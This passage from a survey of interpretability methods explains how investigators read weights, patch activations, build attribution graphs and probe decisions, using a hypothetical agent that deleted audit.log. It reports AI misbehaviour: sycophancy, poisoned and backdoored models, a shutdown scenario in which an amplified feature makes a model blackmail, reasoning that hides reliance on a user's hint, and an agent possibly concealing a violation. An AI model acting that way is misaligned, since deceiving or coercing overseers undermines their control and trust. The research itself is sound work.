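Kundu made three pairs of models from Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google. In each pair, both models trained on the same questions in the same order, each with a hesitant suggestion from the user. One model learned to give the correct answer, and the other, the sycophant, learned to give the suggested one. Claude received the weights of both models and their shared token vectors and vocabulary. It first noted that the size of the difference between the two couldn't show which was which. It then computed how strongly W_OV in each attention head copied the answer labels A to D and 1 to 4, compared with random tokens. Late heads copied labels much more strongly in one model than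 in the other, and Claude identified that model as the sycophant, correctly all six times.

Kundu gives several reasons for caution. The two attempts on each pair named the same head, so there are only three independent successes, and guessing between two options would get all three right one time in eight. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that the same odds apply to Astra's three out of three with attention patterns. The "honest" models did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, so Claude was distinguishing a model that copied the user's letter from one that didn't, which is easier than distinguishing flattery from good judgement. Astra's four failures may be due to poorer materials, since the original post doesn't make clear whether Astra had the token vectors.

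Seeing attention patterns improved Claude's explanation more than its score. With weights alone, Claude named heads in the last two layers, and none of them passed Kundu's test, which required a head to attend much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model than in the honest one. The test can't rule out that those heads mattered for copying. With attention patterns, Claude named heads that ranked first or second of all 72 by this difference in attention. Claude identified the right model both times, but it could point to where the model read the suggestion only when it had the attention patterns.

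Judged by the four conditions, Claude had found a mechanism that copies a letter. No one showed that anything in these models represented the user's approval, so "habit" describes the mechanism better than "aim".

A test at the Alan Turing Institute, reported in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), came closer to a real audit. Astra had to identify language models that had been poisoned, meaning trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. It read the weights as plain text and ran no code. When a small model had been poisoned during its original training, Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs. When the poisoning had been added later by further training, Astra succeeded in seven runs out of ten. It also spotted malicious adapters, small sets of add-on weights, in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described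 the malicious behaviour. An auditor could use such a reader to decide which model to examine first, but would learn nothing about what the model was disposed to do.

### Structure from the weights, names from memory

Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts to name the language a model was trained on, although Kundu had trained one model on English, one on Python code and one on Japanese in Roman letters. Claude had useful evidence, since it estimated that the Python model distinguished about 75 to 100 characters and the others 26 to 38, but it explained the difference away. It never considered Japanese. Astra did better on its version of the task, though its stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62. According to Maier, Astra was choosing among three candidates, while Kundu gave Claude no list.

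Whenever Kundu asked what a network had learned from, Claude relied on its *priors*, the beliefs it held before seeing the evidence. It mistook a network that drew circles for one that drew handwritten digits, a standard exercise for small image models. When Kundu padded the inputs and outputs of four control networks so that their shape wouldn't give the task away, the padded shape happened to match LunarLander, a well-known benchmark in which a spacecraft has to land. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. After Kundu changed the padding, Claude's most common answer became another benchmark with the new shape. In that second round, Claude was right in all seven attempts where it noticed the padding and wrong in the other 21.

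Even the correct answers relied on recalled information about the games. Kundu's Atari networks took as input the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which have no spatial layout. Claude correctly found the bytes with unusually large weights, including 99 and 101 for Breakout, but it had to recall published maps of the game's memory to learn that these two hold the ball's position. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but it didn't recall a matching map and got the game wrong every time.

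Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested whether Claude was reading a network's weights or relying on what it remembered about the dataset. One network sorted pictures from CIFAR-10, a public set with ten classes in a standard order. Claude found two groups of outputs in the last layer and correctly named them vehicles and animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs. Claude still found the group in its new place, but it named each output by the standard order, so it labeled the airplane output "bird". When Ahmed scrambled the weights completely, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10. Most of these results come from single runs, but they agree with Kundu's.

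The weights of Ahmed's network determine that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 behave alike, but not that output 2 stands for airplanes, which depends on how people labelled the training pictures. A reader has to get such names from something outside the network, whether a vocabulary, a description of the inputs, or a memory of something similar. The vocabulary helped a lot in the sycophancy test, where Claude could look up the rows for A, B, C and D.

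This is a serious weakness when looking for intent. "Hides its own violations", like "airplane", is a familiar label that a language model might produce by guessing. It has read many stories about deceptive machines, so if an auditor asks it to find a hidden aim in a model's weights, it is most likely to give a familiar answer. The minimum safeguard is to include models with no hidden aim and see how often it reports one. Testing it on scrambled weights is a useful second control. Willison was delighted that a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, named three of the four games on a laptop. Over 132 attempts, Goworek and colleagues found that it was right a little under 40% of the time, against about 15% on scrambled networks. It could therefore read some information from the weights, but much less reliably than Willison's result suggested.

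### Splitting the weights into parts

*Parameter decomposition* tries to make trained weights easier to read by rewriting them as a sum of simpler pieces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a first version, but it needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method more practical. *Paper Summary*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a later version that works on a language model with 67 million parameters.

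The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which responds to a single input direction and produces output along a single direction. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) is the sum of one piece with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). If a prompt produces the activation (1, 0), the output is (2, 0) with or without the second piece, so the second piece is unimportant on that prompt.

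A real matrix can be split in endless ways, so training searches for a split in which each prompt needs as few pieces as possible:

1. The pieces must add up to the original weights.
2. An auxiliary network predicts, for each prompt, which pieces the model needs.
3. The needed pieces have to reproduce the model's behaviour on that prompt.
4. The procedure looks for combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose partial removal would spoil the result, and training corrects the split and the predictions accordingly.

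The fourth step guards against pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary, but removing only one would change the score by 5.

Goodfire's researchers found about 10,000 pieces in the model's 24 matrices, and many were active in recognisable contexts. Some spanned several attention heads, so analysing one head at a time would miss them. For the prompt "the princess lost her crown", they traced the prediction of "her" to a set of pieces in which two routes were visible. One carried the female gender of "princess" forward, and the other made pronouns that can follow the verb "lost" more likely. Another piece recognised the eyes of emoticons. When the researchers changed it to promote the letter "o", the model gave every emoticon a shocked face. An investigator who can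 predict the effect of such a change probably understands the piece.

Parameter decomposition breaks a model into pieces made of weights, but the training procedure finds those pieces by running the model on many prompts and testing which pieces it can do without. If none of those prompts triggers a particular disposition, the weights behind it must still be somewhere in the sum of the pieces, but the procedure provides no evidence for separating them from the rest or identifying what they do. Goodfire also expects the technique to need further changes before it works on larger models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 40,000 times as many parameters as Goodfire's model.

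### Models with fewer connections

The networks that Astra wrote for itself were far easier to read than trained ones. Its Breakout player had 20,486 weights, of which only 815 weren't zero. A network trained in the usual way to play the same game uses nearly all its weights. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude to each translate Astra's network back into Python without running it. Both of the resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and they showed that the network ignored the bricks.

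In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to stay at zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For a given task, they then removed everything they could without hurting performance. In one task, the model had to close a quoted string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit is simple enough for a person to follow every connection. It first detects the opening mark and classifies it as single or double. An attention head then finds that mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching one.

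Sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable at a given size, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They had early results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, but the method is mainly a way to build an interpretable model and doesn't help much with investigating an agent that has already deleted a file.

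### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Often an investigator has two versions of a model, one from before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and one from after it. The difference between them,

Δ*W* = *W*(after) − *W*(before),

leaves out everything that the two share, such as grammar and geography. If fine-tuning gave the model an unwanted disposition, its cause is in Δ*W*, though it may also depend on what was there before. Fine-tuning leaves traces in activations too, which auditors can use.

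Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, point out that the training data may be secret or too large to go through, which leaves the weight change as the main evidence. In their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, they fine-tune copies of a model in known ways, so that each weight change comes with a correct description, and train an adapter on these examples. With the adapter attached, another fine-tuned copy describes in words how its own training changed it.

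This method runs the changed model instead of inspecting the numbers in Δ*W*. The model's answer is text that could be wrong in the same way as Claude's "English", so an auditor should treat it as a lead and then test whether the model behaves as described. Atkinson raised another difficulty, which applies to all trained readers. They need examples with known answers, which researchers get by planting behaviours themselves. A reader that does well on planted behaviours may not recognise one that arose by accident.

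Kabra and colleagues (2026) train language models, called "Weight Oracles", to work directly with another network's weights. According to Ahmed, the models learn in stages and leave any step that involves no parameters to ordinary code. They reached up to 99% accuracy at simulating small transformers they hadn't seen. This partly answers Ahmed's criticism, because a model can't simulate an unfamiliar network from memory. But a simulation gives the network's output for one input, which an investigator could get with less computation by running the network. A Weight Oracle would offer an advantage if it could also identify which inputs matter.

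### Are the neurons legible already?

Much of this effort assumes that trained networks are tangled, mainly because of the superposition hypothesis. In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that this assumption was largely mistaken and that most neurons in modern language models can be read as they are.

Cammarata's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron in such a model can take positive or negative values, and each side counts as one "neuron pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Earlier estimates were much lower. In a 2023 project that he had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

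Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and better-built models. He retrained InceptionV1, an image model used in much of the field's early research, with the same data and size but a more modern design. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had made sense, but 99 to 100% did in the new version. He also re-examined the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. If the network had been storing the car feature there, later neurons should have read it back out from that combination, but he found none that did.

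He explains most of the remaining oddities by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts detecting new patterns during training that are related to ones it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata admits, and on how many of a neuron's weak responses the auditor includes. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe has one job if we count by the token it promotes, and two if we count by the subjects that activate it. In a model with a million poles, 3% would be 30,000 unexplained poles, and a rare disposition might well be among them.

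His colleagues at Goodfire disagree, writing in the summary of their decomposition work that neurons and attention heads often don't correspond cleanly to interpretable roles, which is why they look for other components. Linsefors, who worked on the decomposition, holds an intermediate position because her doubts about superposition concern only neurons. Researchers at Transluce, a lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, object because, in their view, legible neurons were not enough to explain complex behaviour.

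That last objection matters most for intent, and it would stand even if Cammarata's figure were exactly right. A perfectly legible neuron that fires when a record is about to disappear could exist in an agent that wants to destroy the record or in one that is trying to protect it. The agents would differ in how the neuron's output affects the choice of command, and that effect may involve thousands of other neurons over several layers. Cammarata wants researchers to study those circuits too, and legible neurons would make that easier, but they aren't enough on their own to identify the agent's intent.

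### What the weights leave open

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can in some cases plant behaviour that no efficient inspection will find, even with full access to the weights.

Most investigators don't face an adversary that skilled. Their usual problem is that a model's output also depends on its input, which the weights don't contain. From the matrices of an induction head, they can work out that if some text has appeared before, the head will promote whatever followed it. But whether it promotes "Lovelace" after "Ada" depends on whether the document mentioned Ada Lovelace or Ada Yonath.

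The agent that deleted audit.log is in the same position. Suppose an investigator, with much better methods than today's, found two routes in its weights. One makes deletion more likely when the disk is nearly full, and the other makes it more likely when a file records a violation. The second would be alarming enough to justify taking the agent off the server. But both routes were in the weights on every earlier day, when the agent deleted nothing. To find out which one led to this deletion, the investigator needs the activations from the run in which it happened.

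## Tracing one decision from the prompt to the answer

To trace a decision through a network, an investigator has to pick one token at which the run could have gone another way. "Why did the agent delete audit.log?" is too broad a question, because the agent wrote thousands of tokens before it deleted the file, and each had its own causes. Suppose the agent had just written "rm", the command that deletes a file, and its most likely next tokens were "audit" and "cache", the name of another large file. The investigator can then ask why "audit" scored higher than "cache" and trace both scores back through the activations from that run.

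### Patching a matched pair of prompts

A trace by patching has four steps.

1. *Choose two answers to contrast.* The quantity to explain is the score of "audit" minus the score of "cache". Anything that raises both equally, such as the fact that a file name comes next, cancels out.
2. *Build a matched pair of prompts.* The *clean* prompt is the transcript as it happened. The *corrupted* prompt changes one thing that may have mattered. Here, the log could record only commands that the agent had permission to run. Both prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other.
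3. *Patch.* Run both prompts and save the activations. Then run the corrupted prompt again with one activation restored to its value from the clean run.
4. *Map the path.* Repeat this for other positions and layers, then for single attention heads and MLPs, and connect the ones that matter.

The patching score puts the result of each patch on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

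Each term is the score difference between the two answers in that run. Suppose the difference is 3.0 in the clean run, where the agent prefers "audit", and −1.0 in the corrupted run, where it prefers "cache". If restoring one activation brings the difference to 2.0, the patching score is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75. Restoring that activation recovered three quarters of the change in preference. A score of 1 means the model behaves as it did on the clean prompt, and 0 means the patch had no effect. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that scores outside this range are possible. If the patch had lowered the difference to −2.0, the score would be −0.25, and the restored activation would have shifted the preference further toward "cache".

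The scores of different activations don't have to add up to 1. If the same information passes through one activation in layer 10 and another in layer 20, restoring either one alone may give a score of 0.75, for a total of 1.5.

Using probabilities instead would distort the patch's measured effect. With only two possible answers, differences of −1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 correspond to probabilities of 27%, 88% and 95% for "audit", so the same patch would score about 0.9. A patch that moved the difference from −6 to −3 would be just as strong, but it would raise the probability only from 0.2% to 5%. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the scores. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also prefers the score difference, partly because it can reveal components that push against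 the answer. It recommends matched prompts over the older practice of corrupting a prompt with random noise.

Patching also works in the other direction, by putting a corrupted activation into the clean run, and the two directions test different things. Restoring a clean activation ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back. Corrupting one ("noising") tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ completely when two components work together:

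| How two components produce the answer | Restore one in the corrupted run | Corrupt one in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | The answer comes back | The answer stays |
| Both are needed | The answer doesn't come back | The answer is lost |

An investigator who only corrupts activations could miss a component that has a backup, and restoring activations one at a time could miss two components that work only together. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting the models that score answers during training, supports both methods. It can also set a component to zero when no matched prompt exists.

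The patches that change the answer usually form a path from the words the investigator changed to the final position. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at those words, so a patch anywhere else has no effect. After the last layer, only the final position affects the next token. Attention heads must have carried the difference from the changed words to the final position, and patching layer by layer shows roughly where they did so.

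The route shows where the information travelled, but identifying that information depends on the choice of the second prompt. If the agent switches to "cache" when the log contains no forbidden command, the forbidden command affected its choice. The agent may have been hiding a violation, or the word "denied" may just have drawn attention to that file. A third prompt, in which the log records someone else's violation, would help distinguish these explanations.

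### Attribution graphs

Patching tests differences that an investigator has already thought of. An *attribution graph* needs no such guess. It maps the features that are active on one prompt and estimates how much each contributes to the others and to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in six steps:

1. *Train a replacement for the MLPs.* A cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder, learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one.
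2. *Fit the replacement to the prompt.* The transcoder makes errors, so the researchers add what it missed as separate "error" terms. They also hold attention shares and rescaling factors at the values from the original run. On this prompt, the replacement now gives exactly the same scores as the model.
3. *Draw the nodes.* These are the active features at each position, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likeliest outputs.
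4. *Draw the edges.* An edge is the source's activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the target.
5. *Prune.* An algorithm removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. *Test.* The researchers suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

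The second step makes the fourth possible because, with attention held fixed, every direct effect is linear and a feature's total input is the sum of the edges that lead to it. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2 to the same feature. Each edge is the activation times the weight, so the edges are 3 and 2. "Say Austin" therefore receives a total input of 5, and "Texas" supplies 60% of it.

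Without the error terms, the replacement is a rough copy. The best one for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts that excluded easy ones. Pruning loses more, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. Tests by Ameisen and colleagues give some reassurance. When they suppressed features, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The last step matters because a graph can still show a route that the original model doesn't use.

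Fixing the attention shares also has a drawback, because the graph then shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. If the agent chose "audit" because a head attended to the line about the forbidden command, the graph could include that line's content but omit the reason the head attended to it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using 30 million features. They got a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from those successes, so they show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. A practised reader could usually grasp the overall picture of a graph within one or two hours, though testing it could take longer. Several groups have since re-implemented the method,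 according to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. One implementation, *circuit-tracer*, is free software that computes, displays and tests attribution graphs on small open models such as Gemma-2-2B.

The labels on the nodes need testing as well. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a model that answers "Green" when asked the colour of grass. Two active features both seemed to mean "green", judging by the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second left the answer unchanged. The second fed features for writing colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's code for green into the code for blue.

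The same problem arose with features for desperation. In a test scenario, an assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to blackmail them. Of several "desperation" features, only the one connected to acting on desperation, rather than describing it, made the model blackmail when the researchers amplified it. Information about these connections helps modestly in predicting which feature matters. When Claude Opus 4.7 ranked similar-looking features by their likely effect, knowing the connections improved the right one's average position from 0.457 to 0.355, where 0 means it always ranked first and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

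### Facts, names and sums

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that it both works out the state first and uses a memorised link between the two cities. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, and the two groups together activate "say Austin". A weaker direct connection runs from "Dallas" to "Austin".

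The best evidence for the middle step came from swapping features. The researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features they had found on a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that result. Parallel routes to an answer appeared on almost every prompt they studied, so an answer may have more than one correct explanation.

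Some answers depend on switching off a refusal. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model output an apology stating that it had no record of such a person. The graph contained "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a sport, seemingly at random.

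This mechanism also explains one of the model's mistakes. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active. The model seems to have recognised his name, which suppressed the refusal, even though it didn't know any of his papers. Suppressing the "known answer" features brought the refusal back. This account is probably incomplete, because the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activations, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

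To add 36 and 59, the model uses two routes at once. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, but the same logic would predict 92, so this account doesn't fully explain the results.

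The features for pairs of last digits exist for a mathematical reason. Suppose a single feature tried to detect that two numbers add up to 5, and its input was one amount for the first number plus another for the second, *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*). Then

[*f*(1) + *g*(4)] + [*f*(2) + *g*(3)] = [*f*(1) + *g*(3)] + [*f*(2) + *g*(4)]

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both push the feature over its threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must do so too, and neither of those makes 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, and it uses a kind of lookup table. The entry for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year 1995, because the volume number and the journal's starting date imply a year ending in 5.

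When a user asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph shows no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from the explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add. An incorrect explanation like this is not evidence that the model intends to deceive.

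### Working towards a chosen ending

The clearest small example of something like an intent comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made "habit" the likelier ending, and it also changed words in the middle of the line so that they led up to the new ending. Steering at any other position had no effect. On 25 other poems, the researchers injected a planned word of their choice, and the model ended the line with it 70% of the time.

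*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers used a tool that translates an activation into text and text back into an activation. Its description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions of the text back into activations, and added the difference to the model's residual stream at that position. When they added it with enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. In one run, the line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

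The edit worked only about half the time, and it produced some odd lines, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be partly lost when it is translated.

Both models meet the first two of the four conditions for an intent to end on "rabbit", because the word is present before the line begins and changing it changes the line. Haiku also meets the third to some extent, since it builds a different line to reach a different word. The evidence for the fourth is weaker, because the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the researchers' features missed the plan. These findings concern an aim that lasts for one line of verse, and nobody has traced an agent's plan over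 thousands of tokens in the same detail.

In a more misleading case, a user asked Haiku for a result that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and mentioned getting 4 by hand. Haiku can't calculate that cosine, but it wrote out its steps and gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by the 5 used in the later multiplication. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. The true cosine is about 0.76, so someone who checked only the number might have thought the model had done a rough but honest calculation.

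Lindsey and colleagues then changed the number the user suggested, and the model's steps always led to the new number. When the problem needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can work out, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. In the original problem, the suggested answer guided the steps, but the model presented them as an independent calculation. The graph can't show why the model used the suggestion, because that depends on which parts of the prompt its attention heads attended to. The model might have been trying to please the user, or it might have treated the number as reliable information.

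### Harmful requests

Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, although it will write one for either product alone. The refusal depends on the combination, because mixing the two makes a toxic gas. Looking across many prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular dangers that feed into more general "harmful request" features, which feed into features for refusing. They suspect that the model learned about the particular dangers from ordinary text, and that later training connected them to refusal.

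Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that a chat model encodes its judgement that a request is harmful separately from its refusal. The single direction that earlier work had found to largely control refusal is therefore not the same as that judgement.

The Zhao team compared the model's activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. The informative requests were those the model had handled wrongly, by accepting a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. At the end of the instruction, the activations for an accepted harmful request resembled those for other harmful requests, so they reflected harmfulness. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for other accepted requests, so they reflected what the model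 was about to do.

Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the refusals couldn't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. A direction that represents harm should favour "Certainly", while one that merely produces refusals should favour "No". When the request was harmless, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

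This design shows what a vector that produces "Sorry" represents, which the two-word model left open. It uses a task in which the two possible meanings require opposite outputs. An investigator of the deleted log could look for a similar task, such as one in which concealing a violation requires keeping a file.

Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. The same happened when Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests. Such a model may represent a request as harmful and still help with it.

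Later models show a similar split, though it isn't uniform. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found the two directions almost perpendicular in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with a cosine of 0.16 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). The paper also compared what the decision to refuse depended on in four models. In two it was harm, in one it was moral content more broadly, and in the fourth it was unclear. An investigator therefore can't assume that a refusal mechanism found in one model will be the same in another.

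### Representing something without acting on it

If a model can represent harm and still help, it can presumably represent other things that never affect its decisions. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, a probe on the activations could distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds. Yet the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so the distinction had no visible effect on whether it answered.

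The probe doesn't show that the model knew it couldn't answer and made something up. The answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets, while the unanswerable ones included hypothetical questions and matters of opinion, so a probe could score well by distinguishing these types of question. Even if it did detect answerability, nobody changed the internal state it read to see whether the model would then decline more often.

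Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, did run such an intervention, to study the *user's* intent. Both messages in each pair use identical words to share something the person has made, such as a birdhouse. An earlier sentence implies in one message that they are proud of it and want it acknowledged, and in the other that they want blunt criticism. In six open models, a probe distinguished the two intents perfectly, even in wordings it hadn't seen. On those wordings, a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.

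Three of the six models often gave advice to people who only wanted acknowledgement. They respected the wish in 57% to 65% of cases, and steering raised this to between 85% and 98%. The other three respected it in 82% to 93% of cases without steering. The information was equally readable in all six, so the probe's accuracy did not predict which models would use it.

In a model with 3 billion parameters, the probe was most accurate at layer 24, but steering there with a difference of means failed and tended to produce even more unwanted advice. To get steering to work, Kwon had to use the probe's own direction at layer 30. Strong steering could also make the model withhold criticism from users who had asked for it. The experiment therefore shows that a direction closely related to the representation can control the behaviour, but it doesn't quite show that the model had the user's wish available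 and ignored it.

The same gap matters for audit.log. A probe might show that the agent represented the file as the only record of its commands, but the agent might have chosen the file for its size and never used that information.

### Decisions before the written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and they may make the decision before or during that reasoning. If they decide before it, the investigator should trace the computation at the end of the prompt, and the written reasoning may be only a justification.

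In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call a tool, such as a search engine, or reply without one. They trained probes to predict this decision from activations just before the first token of reasoning. The probes scored above 0.90 on AUROC in all four combinations of two models and two benchmarks. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing would score 0.5. The decision read before the reasoning matched the decision read after it over 80% of the time.

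Steering along the difference between the two kinds of case changed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. Steering along an unrelated direction of similar size changed no decisions. In one example, a user asked a model to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Steered models often defended the new decision in their written reasoning instead of resisting it.

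In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to predict older models' final answers to yes-or-no questions before the models wrote any reasoning. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the steps improved accuracy most. This is what one would expect if models use the written steps to work out answers they can't reach without them. Steering a model towards the wrong answer changed its reply more often than steering equally hard in unrelated directions, and sometimes led it to invent a supporting fact, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

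When a probe can read a decision also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that has to decide whether to intervene. With reasoning switched off, a probe could read the decision from the prompt almost perfectly, scoring 0.997. With reasoning on, probes did little better than a text-only classifier until near the end of the reasoning, when their score rose to 0.976. In that model, the decision seems to form during the reasoning.

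An investigator using a probe can also mistake the word a model is about to write for its decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the moment just before the reasoning mentioned a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the candidate about to be mentioned 96.6% of the time, against a chance level of 23.4%. A probe for the final answer, trained at the same positions, was right 22.1% of the time, against a chance level of 18.6%. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next mention, and Han and colleagues couldn't identify which of these changes was responsible.

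This objection has less force against probes that read the activations before any reasoning, when the answer is still a long way off. But some prompts make one decision very likely, for example when no available tool fits the request, and these probes may detect that property of the prompt instead of a decision about it. The steering experiments don't fully settle which one the probes detect. Esakkiraja and colleagues and Cox and colleagues both kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, so the changed decisions show that the direction influences them at some point, but not that the model had decided before it began to write.

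A more direct test for the deleted log would change only the early state. The investigator would find a matched prompt on which the agent keeps the file, take the agent's activations from just before the reasoning starts, and patch them into the original run at the same point. If the agent then writes different reasoning and keeps the file, the early state influenced the decision. To test whether the reasoning also mattered, the investigator can leave the early state alone, replace the written reasoning with an argument for keeping the file, and see whether the agent still deletes it.

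## Translating activations into words

Tracing a decision is slow and works best when the investigator already has a hypothesis to test. A quick way to find one is to translate into words the activation at a single token, such as the last token before the agent wrote "rm". Investigators can use a fixed matrix to get a ranked list of words, train a second model to describe the activation or answer questions about it, or ask the model itself.

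### The Jacobian lens

The oldest of these tools, the *logit lens*, applies the unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer as if it came from the last one. This works well near the end of the network but often gives nonsense further back, because the remaining layers would have transformed the activation before it reached the unembedding. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, to correct for this, and describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

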